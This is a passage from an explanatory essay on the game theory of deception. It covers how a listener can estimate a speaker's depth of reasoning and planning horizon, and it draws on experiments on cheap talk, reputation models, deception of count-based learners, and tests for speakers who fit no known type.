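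The defender loses to every sophisticated attacker while guarding the place the attacker falsely announced, but he isn't fooled. When he hears "Calais", he correctly puts the chance of a landing at Normandy at 20 in 50, and he guards Calais because an error there would hurt him more. The lie doesn't deceive him by Sobel's test either, because it leaves his belief closer to the truth than a truthful announcement would. If the attacker had truthfully said "Normandy", the defender would have put the chance of a landing there at zero, since only liars in this population say "Normandy".

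This equilibrium is pure, which means the sophisticated players on each side follow one fixed plan. It holds only if there are fewer than *a* sophisticated attackers for each truth-teller. The example has 20 sophisticated attackers, below the limit of 45. If *a* is 1.4 and there are three liars for every truth-teller, sophisticated attackers must make up less than 26 per cent of all attackers, which Crawford thinks plausible. If there were 50 sophisticated attackers alongside the 30 truth-tellers, the defender who heard "Calais" would lose 50 by guarding Calais and only 45 by guarding Normandy. He would move to Normandy, the sophisticated attackers would stop landing there, and he would have to move back. The sophisticated players then have to randomise, which makes the equilibrium mixed.

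In some mixed equilibria the attacker randomises only his message, and sophisticated players keep a smaller advantage over naive ones. The advantage disappears when sophisticated players are common enough on both sides. Every defender then loses 0.6 on average and every attacker gains 0.6, the same as if nobody had said anything.

To see how this protects a naive defender, suppose that of every 100 attackers, 15 are truth-tellers, 20 are liars and 65 are sophisticated, and that of every 100 defenders, 30 are believers, 20 are inverters and 50 are sophisticated. The naive attackers account for 35 landings at Calais in every 100. Sophisticated attackers add five more, and divide their announcements so that 40 per cent of landings are at Calais after either message. A believer who hears "Calais" guards Calais, and loses 1 when the landing is at Normandy, which happens 60 per cent of the time.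 If he hears "Normandy", he guards Normandy, and loses 1.5 when the landing is at Calais, which happens 40 per cent of the time. His average loss is 0.6 either way, which is his safe value, so he no longer loses anything by believing the message.

The attackers randomise because the sophisticated defenders offset the naive ones. After "Calais", the 20 inverters guard Normandy and 20 of the 50 sophisticated defenders join them. After "Normandy", the 30 believers guard Normandy and 10 sophisticated defenders join them. Either way, 40 of the 100 defenders guard Normandy, so neither announcement gives the attacker an edge. With *a* at 1.5, the sophisticated players can offset the naive ones only if believers and inverters each make up at most 40 per cent of defenders, and naive attackers make up at most 40 per cent of attackers.

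Crawford suggests that populations may drift towards this state. Sophisticated players earn more wherever naive ones are losing, so sophisticated players should become more common until their advantage is gone or too small to justify the effort of sophistication. Naive players can then survive alongside them.

In the model, the defender needs to know only the payoffs and the rough share of each type, not the level of the individual attacker he faces. Crawford argues that people can learn those shares from other conflicts that are only loosely similar. In the example, the defender could have underestimated the number of sophisticated attackers by half and still been right to guard Calais. But this conclusion depends on naive attackers heading for Calais. If many of them picked a beach at random, the defender's calculation would change.

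### How many steps people take in experiments

Most of the evidence on these shares comes from games in which speakers want to exaggerate. Cai and Wang (2006) tested Sobel and Crawford's theory of biased speakers in the laboratory. Speakers revealed more of the truth, and listeners relied more on messages, than the theory allows. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, sum up 25 years of such experiments. Speakers convey less as their interests move away from the listener's, as the theory predicts, but the experiments provide little support for its main prediction about which messages and actions people choose.

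The most detailed look at speakers' levels is *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009), the manuscript of the five-number experiment that Crawford describes. In its main version, 36 students at the California Institute of Technology played 45 rounds each, with a new partner every round. The listener earned 110 points for choosing the true number, 90 for missing by one and about 57 for missing by two. The speaker earned the most when the listener's choice exceeded the true number by a given gap of zero, one or two, which both players knew.

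| Gap | Correlation between truth and listener's choice | Same, in the most informative equilibrium | Listener's average points | Same, in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 101.3 | 110.0 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0 | 80.6 | 80.8 |

With a gap of two, the listeners earned no more than they would have by ignoring every message. The speakers did not exploit them on average, but the listeners relied on the messages too heavily to benefit from the information the speakers revealed. Given how the speakers behaved, a listener would have done best to choose 2 after any message from 1 to 4, and 3 after a 5.

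A speaker's level determines what his number means. With a gap of one, a level-1 speaker adds one to the truth, a level-2 speaker adds two, and a speaker who follows the equilibrium adds three, up to the maximum of 5. Wang and colleagues' level-2 speaker expects the listener to subtract one, so he exaggerates more than a level-1 speaker. A "4" therefore means the true number is 4 if the speaker is truthful, 3 if he is level 1, 2 if he is level 2, and 1 if he follows the equilibrium. A "5" is harder to interpret because even a level-1 speaker sends it when the truth is either 4 or 5.

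Wang and colleagues estimated a type for each of 17 speakers in the main version:

| Type of speaker | Number of speakers |
|---|---|
| Tells the truth (level 0) | 1 |
| Level 1 | 4 |
| Level 2 | 3 |
| Best-responds to how listeners actually behave | 4 |
| Follows the equilibrium | 4 |
| Fits no type | 1 |

In an earlier version, where the same two people played each other throughout, a third of the speakers were truthful. The researchers attribute the difference to repeated play. Their overall figures, which appear to combine both versions, put 18 per cent of speakers as truthful, 25 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 14 per cent as best-responding to real listeners and 18 per cent as following the equilibrium. On these figures, a listener who assumed that every speaker was at level 1, or that every speaker was at level 2, would be wrong about three in four, though the samples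 are small and the students were unusually good at mathematics.

The researchers also tracked where speakers looked on the screen and got usable data from ten people in the main version. Speakers looked at the payoffs for the true number about five times as long as at those for any other number. A statistical model that used both their gaze and their messages guessed the true number wrong 29 per cent of the time with a gap of one and 38 per cent with a gap of two. The real listeners were wrong 59 and 78 per cent of the time. The speakers didn't know that anyone might use their gaze against them, and they could have learned to fake it.

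With a gap of two, speakers who paid more attention to the listener's payoffs told larger lies (0.88 on average, against 0.71 for the rest). This may be useful to a listener without an eye tracker, because a speaker who takes a close interest in what she stands to gain may be working out how she will react.

A betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues (2014), which Crawford describes, found a similar spread of levels. One of three equally likely states occurs. Player 1 learns only whether it is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each then chooses to bet or pass. If either passes, both get 10, and if both bet they get these amounts:

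| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

At level 1, a player 1 who knows only that the state is A or B assumes that player 2's choice is unrelated to the state. He expects to average 15 by betting, so he bets. At level 2, he realises that player 2 will never bet in state A. The bet can then go ahead only in state B, where he gets 5, so he passes. At level 3, player 2 realises that player 1 will bet only in state C, where she gets 5, so she passes too. Nobody who reasons this far ends up in a bet, yet half the participants chose to bet. The researchers found groups whose choices matched levels 1, 2 and 3, and one group that matched none of them. A level-1 player does not consider why the other side is willing to bet, which is the same mistake as taking a seller's word without considering why he gives it.

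Oey and colleagues studied a game in which listeners could challenge a claim. A bigger lie gained the speaker more if the listener accepted it, but it was easier to spot, and listeners were penalised for false accusations. A coin-tossing example shows the difficulty for both speaker and listener. A speaker tosses ten coins out of sight and earns £1 for each head he reports. Two thirds of speakers are honest, and the rest always report the same figure. If the liars report nine heads, 97 per cent of all reports of nine are false, because an honest speaker hardly ever gets nine. If they report six, only 56 per cent of reports of six are false, because six heads is a common result.

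A speaker who ignored the listener's reasoning would lie differently from one who considered it. If he thought she challenged claims at random, he would always tell the biggest lie. If only his conscience restrained him, the size of his lie would depend on the truth and not on what she would find plausible. In the first of two experiments, speakers adjusted the size of their lies to how common each outcome was and to what each side stood to gain, and listeners adjusted their challenges to the same things. In the second, speakers adjusted their lies to what the listener believed was common, even when they knew she was mistaken.

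An outrageous claim is therefore a sign that the speaker has not thought much about his listener. A moderate claim is harder to interpret, because it could come from an honest speaker or from a liar who has tailored it to what he thinks she will believe. She is more likely to catch a liar if she checks the claim against something he doesn't know she knows.

### Why a speaker's level can change

A listener's estimate of a speaker's level in one game may not hold in the next. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had the same people in Taiwan play the five-number game and a simpler three-number game, and classified more speakers as level 2 in the simpler game.

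Competition may also lead people to reason further ahead. Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, note that earlier studies generally found that people stopped after one level of reasoning. They modelled data from strictly competitive games, which are simpler to represent, and found that people's choices were consistent with three levels. If this holds for lying, a listener should expect an enemy to reason more steps ahead with her than she has seen him do with his friends.

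The level of reasoning a speaker shows also depends on what he thinks of the listener. In the five-number game, the speakers who best-responded to real listeners looked like level-2 players when the gap was one and like equilibrium players when it was two. Their ability stayed the same between rounds, but the exaggeration that worked best changed. A man capable of a double bluff will tell a plain lie to someone he considers gullible. His observed level is therefore only a minimum estimate of his ability, and the listener should give more weight to what he has said to people as wary as herself, with similar stakes.

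The listener should also expect to learn too slowly. In a study by Qu and colleagues, participants played programmed opponents they believed were people, and some gradually worked out how the opponent reasoned. In the study's model, a player raises the strength of each piece of evidence to a power before updating. The correct power is 1, but the fitted values for the three groups were between 0.05 and 0.22. In the box game, a true statement to the trusting colleague should have moved the odds on honesty from 3:1 to 15:1. A listener who learned at those rates would move them to at most a little over 4:1, so she would do well to write the odds down and work out each change on paper.

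## Estimating how far ahead the speaker plans

The listener has to work out when a lie would benefit the speaker most, and whether the speaker looks far enough ahead to wait for that moment. Comparing what the speaker tells different people won't expose a liar who is waiting for a bigger gain.

### Earning trust and spending it

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge him only by what he does. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. He therefore benefits from building an honest record, and in some situations he later benefits from using that record to deceive her.

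A simpler model than Sobel's shows when an adviser would lie. The adviser earns *h* each round he tells his client the truth. He can instead lie and gain *s*, but then she never listens to him again. He values income one round away at a fraction *d* of the same income today. This discount factor measures his patience.

If he tells the truth forever, his income is worth *h* + *dh* + *d*²*h* + …, which equals *h*/(1 − *d*). When *h* is 1 and *d* is 0.9, this is 10, so he prefers permanent honesty to any lie that gains him less than 10.

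The same threshold determines whether he delays a lie he means to tell. If he waits one round, he gains *h* but gets *s* a round later, when it is worth only *ds* to him, so he loses (1 − *d*)*s*. He is therefore better off waiting as long as *s* is below *h*/(1 − *d*). If his lie would gain him 8, he gains 1 and loses 0.8 with each round of waiting, so he keeps waiting. If it would gain him 12, he would lose 1.2 by waiting, so he lies at once.

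Suppose an adviser and his client both know they will deal with each other exactly ten times, and the client believes him until she catches him lying. The table gives each plan's total value to the adviser, as he sees it in the first round.

| When he lies | If the lie gains 8 | If the lie gains 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Round 5 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Round 10 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| Never | 6.5 | 6.5 |

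The adviser who stands to gain 12 reveals his dishonesty before the client has come to rely on him. The one who stands to gain 8 behaves exactly as an honest man would for nine rounds, then lies in the tenth because he has nothing left to lose.

Patience and a long planning horizon are slightly different. When every round offers the same gain, an adviser has to look only one round ahead to see that waiting is worthwhile. A longer horizon matters when the prize is several rounds away, as it was for the man who repaid his neighbour three loans of 20 and then disappeared with 500. At the first loan, a thief who looks three loans ahead sees the 500 and repays, but one who looks no more than two ahead sees only loans of 20 and keeps the money.

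Suppose that of every 100 borrowers, 70 are honest, 20 are thieves who look at most two loans ahead, and 10 are thieves who look further. The 20 short-sighted thieves keep the first loan. The other 80 borrowers repay three times, but 10 of them will keep the big loan of 500, so the chance of losing it is one in eight. If the neighbour would earn 50 in interest on the big loan, she breaks even when the chance of losing it is 50/550, or one in eleven. One in eight is higher, so she should refuse.

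A neighbour who never plans more than one loan ahead may not think of the third group, the thieves who plan far enough ahead to repay the first 20. She remembers the man's record correctly, but she reasons that a thief would have kept the 20, so she concludes that he isn't a thief and lends him the 500.

An enemy can also prepare a betrayal by doing nothing. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy whose target knows he is an adversary but not whether he has a secret source. The spy delays using his information so that he appears ignorant, and the target then acts more openly on what it knows. A target that took his inaction as proof of ignorance would be making the neighbour's mistake.

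### Limiting the stakes

The client can't easily change how patient her adviser is, but she may be able to change the future rewards he is waiting for. The adviser whose lie gains him 8, in a relationship with no end in sight, stays honest because permanent honesty is worth 10 to him. If a decision then comes up that is three times as important as usual, the truth earns him 3 and a lie gains him 24. Honesty is now worth 12 to him, 3 in this round and 9 in all the later ones, so he lies.

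In general, a decision *m* times as important as usual tempts him to lie when 8*m* is more than *m* + 9, that is, when *m* is more than 9/7. The client can therefore trust him with decisions up to about 29 per cent more important than usual, and should cap the stakes there. If she can split the triple decision into three ordinary ones and take them in separate rounds, he is honest again. *Credibility*, a set of course notes on a chapter of Dixit and Nalebuff's *Thinking Strategically*, gives contracts with house builders as an example of moving in small steps. A customer who pays for the foundations, then the walls, then the roof never risks the price of the whole house.

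She can also start with small loans and raise them slowly, which tempts a thief to reveal himself while he can do little harm. If he gains nothing by repaying a loan except the chance to steal the next one, and his discount factor is 0.9, he prefers to steal the present loan unless the next is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as large. A lender who starts at 20 and raises her loans by 10 per cent each time will therefore lose the first 20 to him. The neighbour's loans jumped from 20 to 500, which gave him a strong reason to wait.

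Slow increases make honest borrowers wait a long time for larger loans. At 10 per cent a step, a loan needs 34 increases to grow from 20 to 500. If the thief's discount factor is 0.99, the lender has to keep each increase to about 1 per cent, and reaching 500 takes more than 300 steps. A permanent cap on loan size is more practical against a thief that patient.

Raising the stakes faster has a different use. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied repeated cheap talk in which the listener, rather than the speaker, may have a hidden bias. The speaker reveals what he knows as long as she has always acted as an unbiased listener would. If her potential bias is large and her initial reputation is bad, the stakes start small and rise in the equilibrium that is best for both sides. So much of the relationship's value then lies in the future that a biased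 listener is indifferent between acting unbiased and revealing her bias. The larger the potential conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow.

The same incentive would work on a biased speaker, but it would delay his lie rather than expose him. A listener who mainly wants to identify liars should raise the stakes slowly. If she wants useful information from a speaker she doesn't trust, she can raise them quickly, as long as she is prepared for him to lie when they stop rising.

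### Hiding the last round

The adviser in the ten-round example lies in the tenth round. The client could ignore him then, but if he expects that, he will lie in the ninth. If he expects her to ignore him in the ninth too, he will lie in the eighth. Repeating the argument back to the first round leaves no round in which she trusts him.

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) studied this puzzle in a game where a chain store faces possible competitors in one town after another. Reasoning backward from the last town implies that the store will never fight one competitor to scare off the rest. They added a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs, which makes a reputation worth having even when everyone knows which round is the last.

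*Reputation Effects* (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2024) estimates how many rounds before the end that reputation stops working. If competitors initially believe there is a probability *μ* that the store is a committed fighter, they stay away until about the last log *μ*/log *π* rounds, where *π* is a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With *μ* at 1/100 and *π* at 1/2, that is the last six or seven rounds, whether the game has 20 rounds or 2,000.

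Similarly, a client who thinks her adviser might be truly honest can rely on him for most of a long relationship, but she should become careful several rounds before the end, not just in the last one. The same unravelling threatens wartime double agents. *Le Bureau des Légendes* models agents who serve two rival services, and unravelling is one reason the arrangement always collapses in that model.

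Another defence is to have no known last round. Suppose that after each round the relationship continues with probability 0.9. It still lasts ten rounds on average, but the adviser never knows that he has reached the end. He already discounted next round's income to 0.9 of today's, and now he has a 0.9 chance of collecting it, so he values it at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of income today. The largest gain he will forgo drops from 10 to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3.

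| Chance of continuing after each round | Average number of rounds | Largest gain he will forgo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No end | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.8 |

With an uncertain end date, an adviser who gains 5 by lying stays honest throughout, whereas he would have lied in the last of ten known rounds. But an adviser who gains 8, and who would have been honest for nine of the ten known rounds, lies in the first. He stays honest only if the chance of continuing after each round is above 97.2 per cent, which means an average of more than 36 rounds. An uncertain end date therefore protects her only if the relationship is likely to last or he gains little by lying.

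### Listeners who predict from past behaviour

The neighbour judged the borrower by counting the loans he had repaid. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a deceiver can take from people who learn this way. Their learners are count-based, meaning that their choices depend only on how often the other player has taken each action, not on the order. The type of learner they study most closely always picks the action that would have earned the most against the other player's past actions. This would be the right choice if the other player were picking actions at random with fixed probabilities.

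These games have no messages, so the deceiver misleads the learner through his record of play. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a pool shark, who loses games on purpose until someone will play him for money.

To measure what deception adds, they compare the deceiver with a player who announces fixed probabilities for his actions and keeps to them, while the other side chooses the best response. An attacker who announces a 0.4 probability of landing at Calais and keeps to it is unpredictable but, in their terms, not deceptive. The deception bonus is how much better the attacker does with the best planned sequence of actions than with the best announced probabilities.

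In one of their games, a man hides a coin in the left or the right box. A woman can guess where it is, winning £1 from him if she is right and paying him £1 if she is wrong. She can also pass, which gives her a tenth of a penny and him nothing. When two choices have the same past score, she prefers left to right and right to passing.

If he announces that he will pick each box half the time, a guess earns her nothing on average, so she passes and he gets zero. If he announces any other odds, she guesses the likelier box and he loses money. The best announced mixture therefore earns him nothing. But he can do better by alternating, starting with the right box:

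| Round | What left, right and passing would have earned her so far | Her choice | Where the coin is | His gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Left | Right | £1 |
| 2 | −£1, £1, 0.1p | Right | Left | £1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.2p | Pass | Right | 0 |
| 4 | −£1, £1, 0.3p | Right | Left | £1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0.4p | Pass | Right | 0 |
| 6 | −£1, £1, 0.5p | Right | Left | £1 |

He is £4 ahead after six rounds and gains another £1 every second round after that, reaching £51 after 100 rounds. She would have made a small profit by passing every time, so he is exploiting her. The coin alternates between right and left, a pattern that a child watching the game would soon notice but a learner who only counts can't detect.

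Unlike the man with the coin, the deceiver in a second game has to give something up to mislead the other player, and a longer planning horizon helps him. A trader can deal fairly or cheat, and his customer can trust him or check the goods. Dealing fairly earns him nothing, while cheating earns him 1 if she checks and much more, say 10, if she trusts him. She does better to trust him if he deals fairly and to check if he cheats.

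A trader who considers only the present round always cheats, because cheating pays him more whatever she does. She learns to check every time, and he earns 1 a round. A trader who looks one round ahead deals fairly in the first round. Her record of him then favours trust, so he cheats her in the second round and gains 10. Her record now slightly favours checking, so he deals fairly in the third round to win her trust back. She keeps trusting him after each fair round, so he can repeat this indefinitely and average 5 a round.

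Some deceptions take much longer to prepare. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the deceiver has only five actions but must play 12,900 rounds for no payoff before the learner makes the one move he can profit from. He cannot induce that move by repeating a short pattern of actions.

Finding the best deception can also be very hard. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, even in zero-sum games, it is NP-hard to find a sequence of actions that earns the deceiver within any constant factor of the most he could get from the main type of learner they study. NP-hard means that no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the games grow. The problem remains NP-hard if the deceiver accepts a shortfall of up to *T*^α, where *T* is the number of rounds and α is any fixed number between 0 and 1.

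This gives the learner less protection than it seems to, because the result concerns the hardest games. In the coin game, anyone could work out the winning pattern by hand. When the deceiver has few actions, an exact method finds his best sequence by checking every possible set of counts. With two actions and 100 rounds, there are only a few thousand sets. If the learner remembers only recent rounds, another method guarantees the deceiver at least half the maximum. Its running time stays manageable even when her memory is long, provided he has few actions. Even if he doesn't know exactly how she learns, he can experiment and still get close to half the maximum over a long game, provided he knows a list of possible learning rules and has an action that in effect clears her memory.

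Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in games with random payoffs, with 500 trials per setting. On average, the bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the two sides' payoffs were unrelated, and in zero-sum games it grew with the number of actions. In both kinds of game it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so this type of learner doesn't become harder to fool with experience. He can't fool her if one of her actions is best whatever he does, because his record then can't change her choice. Some other learning rules also limit what a deceiver can gain.

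### Why accurate averages can mislead

A listener can have correct statistics about liars and still trust one at the worst moment. In *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), players have only coarse knowledge of each other's strategies. This knowledge is correct, but they draw their conclusions from the simplest theory that fits it. *Towards a theory of deception*, a working-paper version, describes players as knowing only the average reaction of other players over a group of situations. It also shows that when players reason this way, reputation can matter even in zero-sum games.

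Suppose a relationship lasts ten rounds and the tenth matters most. Half of all speakers are always honest. The others tell the truth for nine rounds and lie in the tenth. The listener knows that dishonest speakers lie in one round out of ten, but not that it is always the same round. Her simplest theory is that each statement by a dishonest speaker has a one-in-ten chance of being a lie.

On that theory, a dishonest speaker has a 39 per cent chance of telling the truth in all of the first nine rounds. After nine true statements, she lowers the chance that this speaker is dishonest from 50 to 28 per cent. She puts the chance that his tenth statement is a lie at a tenth of that, or 2.8 per cent. The real chance of a lie is 50 per cent, because both kinds of speaker always tell the truth in the first nine rounds.

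Ettinger and Jehiel connect this way of thinking with what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining behaviour by a person's character when it depends on the situation. The listener thinks of the speaker as a man who lies a tenth of the time and overlooks that he lies when it matters.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, later tested the idea in the laboratory. Some speakers were well disposed towards the listener and others were not, and one key period counted for more than the rest. In several versions of the game, roughly a quarter of the time, ill-disposed speakers told the truth until the key period and then lied. This tactic had a higher expected payoff than any other strategy observed. Most listeners who had not yet caught the speaker in a lie showed no special caution in the key period. The standard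 equilibrium did not predict this behaviour, but a model in which three quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely could explain it.

The speakers who didn't use the best tactic were giving up money, so a listener should expect experienced liars to use it more than a quarter of the time. She can protect herself by keeping separate records for small and large occasions. In the ten-round example, a listener who looked only at past tenth rounds would find that half the speakers lied. If she has never seen this speaker on a large occasion, she should rely on how other speakers behaved on large occasions.

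### Measuring a player's foresight

In some games, a player's mistakes reveal how far ahead he sees. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent’s Foresight and Optimal Choices*, used a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. The second player can always win by taking enough items to bring each round's total to four. If the first player takes three, for example, the second takes one. After two rounds, the first player has to take the last item.

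Suppose two players take turns removing one to three items, and whoever takes the last one loses. A player facing seven items should take two. If he takes three, his opponent can take three of the remaining four and leave him the last one. Misjudging the opponent can't explain this mistake, because taking two lets him win whatever the opponent does. Rampal found that such mistakes became rarer as fewer items remained, as one would expect if people see only a few moves ahead. A model of limited foresight fitted the choices better than the level-k models he tried.

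He mainly wanted to know whether skilled players would exploit this weakness. The winner earned 500 points if he moved first and 200 if he moved second, and the loser earned 50. Before each game, both players said which position they wanted, and the computer followed the choice of one player, picked at random. A player who asks to go first gives up a certain win for a larger prize that he gets only if his opponent makes a mistake. Going first earns more points on average if the chance of a mistake is above one in three.

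In the first experiment, 74 students at Ohio State University practised for 12 rounds and then played alongside 80 newcomers. The practised players knew whether each opponent was experienced. They generally chose to go second against experienced opponents, but were significantly more likely to choose the losing first position against newcomers. In a second experiment, they saw only how the opponent had done in a similar game against a computer, and they were more likely to go first against someone who had lost.

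People can estimate how far ahead someone plans from a single earlier game and use that estimate against them. A listener should be suspicious when a capable speaker accepts terms that would cost him money if she played well, because he may have decided that she won't. She can also judge his foresight from an earlier game, but he may have made mistakes on purpose, as a pool shark does. His good moves are therefore better evidence that he plans far ahead than his mistakes are that he doesn't.

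In repeated dealings, the listener has to estimate a speaker's horizon and level together. In a trust game, for example, one player sends money to another, the amount is multiplied on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. A recipient who returns a generous share in an early round may care about fairness, want larger transfers in later rounds, or be thinking about what the sender will conclude from his generosity. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, developed a way to infer horizon and level together from players' choices in this game.

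### Telling a patient liar from an honest speaker

A listener without a computer can separate a speaker's depth of reasoning from his planning horizon by changing one thing at a time. An honest speaker keeps the same story throughout, but a speaker who reasons about his listeners changes it when the listener changes, and one who plans ahead changes it when the end of the relationship or a large prize is near.

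Suppose 60 of every 100 speakers are honest. Another 20 are liars who think only about the present round and lie to a trusting listener whenever they recognise one, which happens four times in five. The last 20 are patient liars, who tell the truth until their final dealing with someone and then lie nine times in ten. The listener first learns that the speaker told the truth to a trusting colleague in the middle of a long relationship. She then learns that he also told the truth to a trusting customer in what he knew was their last dealing.

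| What she knows | Honest | Liar who thinks only about this round | Patient liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| He told the colleague the truth | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| He also told the departing customer the truth | 96% | 1% | 3% |

The first piece of evidence makes a patient liar slightly more likely, because it rules out most impatient liars. Further true statements to the colleague would rule out the rest and raise the probability of a patient liar towards a quarter. A single true statement in a final dealing lowers that probability to 3 per cent.

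That statement is good evidence only if the speaker had something to gain by lying and thought nobody else would hear of it. If he expected the departing customer to talk to others, that round wasn't really his last. The listener should therefore look for occasions when the relationship was close to ending or the stakes jumped, such as a contract about to expire, a client moving abroad, or an unusually large order. She doesn't need to find them while the stakes stay capped and the relationship is likely to continue, because a patient liar whose gain is below the threshold then behaves as an honest man would, and she can use his advice without knowing which he is.

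A long horizon can also make a speaker lie when he wants exactly what the listener wants. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models such an adviser, who fears that the listener will think him biased. Suppose he believes a town should build a small bridge, and everyone knows that advisers paid by builders always recommend building. If he recommends the bridge, he will look like one of them, and the council may ignore him when it plans a motorway. So he advises against the bridge. If he cares enough about his reputation, his advice conveys no information in equilibrium.

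He lies about small matters so that he will be believed about large ones, and his record is then the reverse of a patient liar's. A listener who only counted false statements would dismiss him and keep trusting the patient liar. She should also note what was at stake in each lie and whether it gained the speaker anything beyond her good opinion.

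## Noticing that the speaker reasons beyond your model

A listener who estimates a speaker's level of reasoning and planning horizon is choosing among the kinds of speaker she can imagine. If the real speaker isn't one of these, more evidence can make her more certain of a wrong answer. But she can still notice that his behaviour fits none of them, and she can protect herself without understanding his plan.

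### Why a listener cannot model a deeper speaker

In the box game, the level-2 listener expects a lie and opens the other box. The double-bluffer anticipates this and names the right box. To predict him, she would have to recognise her habit of inverting messages, see that he exploits it, and open the box he names. But that would make her a level-4 listener, and a level-5 speaker could outwit her.

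The listener can't solve this by imagining a speaker who understands her completely. His complete model of her would include her model of him, which would include his model of her, and so on without end. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) note in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that every model of nested reasoning has this limit. The listener may well suspect that the speaker is cleverer than she is, but according to *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a player can't reconstruct reasoning deeper than her own, even when she believes someone else is capable of it.

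Alon and colleagues measure reasoning by "depth of mentalising", which starts at −1 for a player who doesn't reason about the other side at all. A depth of −1 corresponds to level 0, a depth of 0 to level 1, and a depth of 1 to level 2.

### How a listener becomes certain of the wrong type

Suppose a listener knows of two kinds of adviser and thinks them equally likely. Honest advisers get 5% of their statements wrong, and liars make false statements 80% of the time. Her actual adviser fits neither kind because he lies only when a lie gains him a lot, and 12 of his first 40 statements turn out to be false.

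If she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, she will put the odds that the adviser is honest at more than 30,000 to 1. Yet the chance that an honest adviser would make 12 or more mistakes in 40 statements is less than one in two million. She favours honesty only because a liar would be even less likely to tell the truth 28 times.

Bayes' rule divides her belief among the types on her list, and the shares always add up to 100 per cent. If every type is wrong, the one that fits best still ends up with nearly all of her belief. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) point out in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* that such beliefs measure how likely each type is relative to the others, not whether any of them is correct.

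### A deception in twelve offers

Alon and colleagues simulated a deceiver who exploits this weakness in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a proposer has £1 and offers the receiver part of it, in steps of 10p. If she accepts, she gets the offer and he keeps the rest. If she refuses, neither gets anything. The players exchange no messages, so she has to judge him by his offers.

The receiver is at level 1 and knows three types of level-0 proposer. The first is equally likely to offer any of 11 amounts from nothing to £1. The other two are hagglers. One wants to keep at least 10p of each pound, and the other at least 50p. A haggler usually opens with a low offer and raises it if the receiver refuses. He never offers more than she has already accepted.

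She should treat these types differently. Refusing a haggler's low offers pushes up his later ones, so she starts by refusing. Alon and colleagues count even this as deception, because she gives the haggler a false idea of what she will accept. A random proposer's next offer doesn't depend on her answer, so refusing him only costs her money. She accepts everything he offers and expects to average 50p a round.

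A level-2 proposer can simulate her beliefs and choices through to the last round. He would like her to accept everything, so he imitates the random proposer:

1. He opens with a fairly generous offer, which a haggler would rarely make.
2. She concludes that he is probably random.
3. He cuts his offers sharply.
4. She accepts the low offers, because she thinks that refusing them would change nothing.

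In the simulations, the receiver believed throughout that the deceiver acted at random. A deceiver who wanted at least 10p of each pound kept about 40 per cent more than she expected, and one who wanted at least 50p kept about 70 per cent more.

Her updating fails because a random proposer is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. The chance that he offers 10p ten times in a row is about one in 26 billion, but any other particular sequence of ten offers is just as unlikely. So the low offers never make the random type look less likely than a fair-looking mixture would.

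The deceiver can pose as a random type, but any other disguise also works if it makes the receiver treat him better than she would if she knew what he was.

### Testing whether he fits any known type

The receiver can check whether the deceiver behaves like any kind of speaker she knows, even though she can't work out what he is doing. Alon and colleagues compare her to ants guarding a nest against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards can detect the parasite without understanding its disguise if they notice that it eats but never works.

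They give her two tests to run after every round:

1. For each type on her list, she checks whether the proposer's offers form a typical pattern for that type.
2. She checks whether her total reward so far is within the range that type would normally give her.
3. She strikes off any type that fails either test. She never restores it, because the model assumes that players don't change type during a game.
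4. If at least one type remains, she keeps playing as her beliefs recommend. If none remains, she switches to a fixed policy that requires no beliefs about him.

In a zero-sum game, the fixed policy is minimax, which means she chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best. In a mixed-motive game such as this one, it is a grim trigger, which means she refuses every later offer, even though refusing costs her money too.

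The simpler of the pattern test's two versions compares frequencies and suits types whose choices don't depend on earlier rounds. An adviser passes as a given type if the frequency of each of his actions is within a fraction δ of the frequency expected of that type. With δ at 0.5, he passes as honest if 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of his statements are false. A liar tells the truth one time in five, so an adviser passes as a liar if 10 to 30 per cent of his statements are true, which means 70 to 90 per cent are false. The adviser with 12 false statements in 40, or 30 per cent, fits neither type, so the listener rules out both, although her updated beliefs favoured honesty by 30,000 to 1.

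This test needs a long record. After 40 statements, an honest adviser would fail it 27 per cent of the time, sometimes because they made no mistakes. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ vary with the length of the record.

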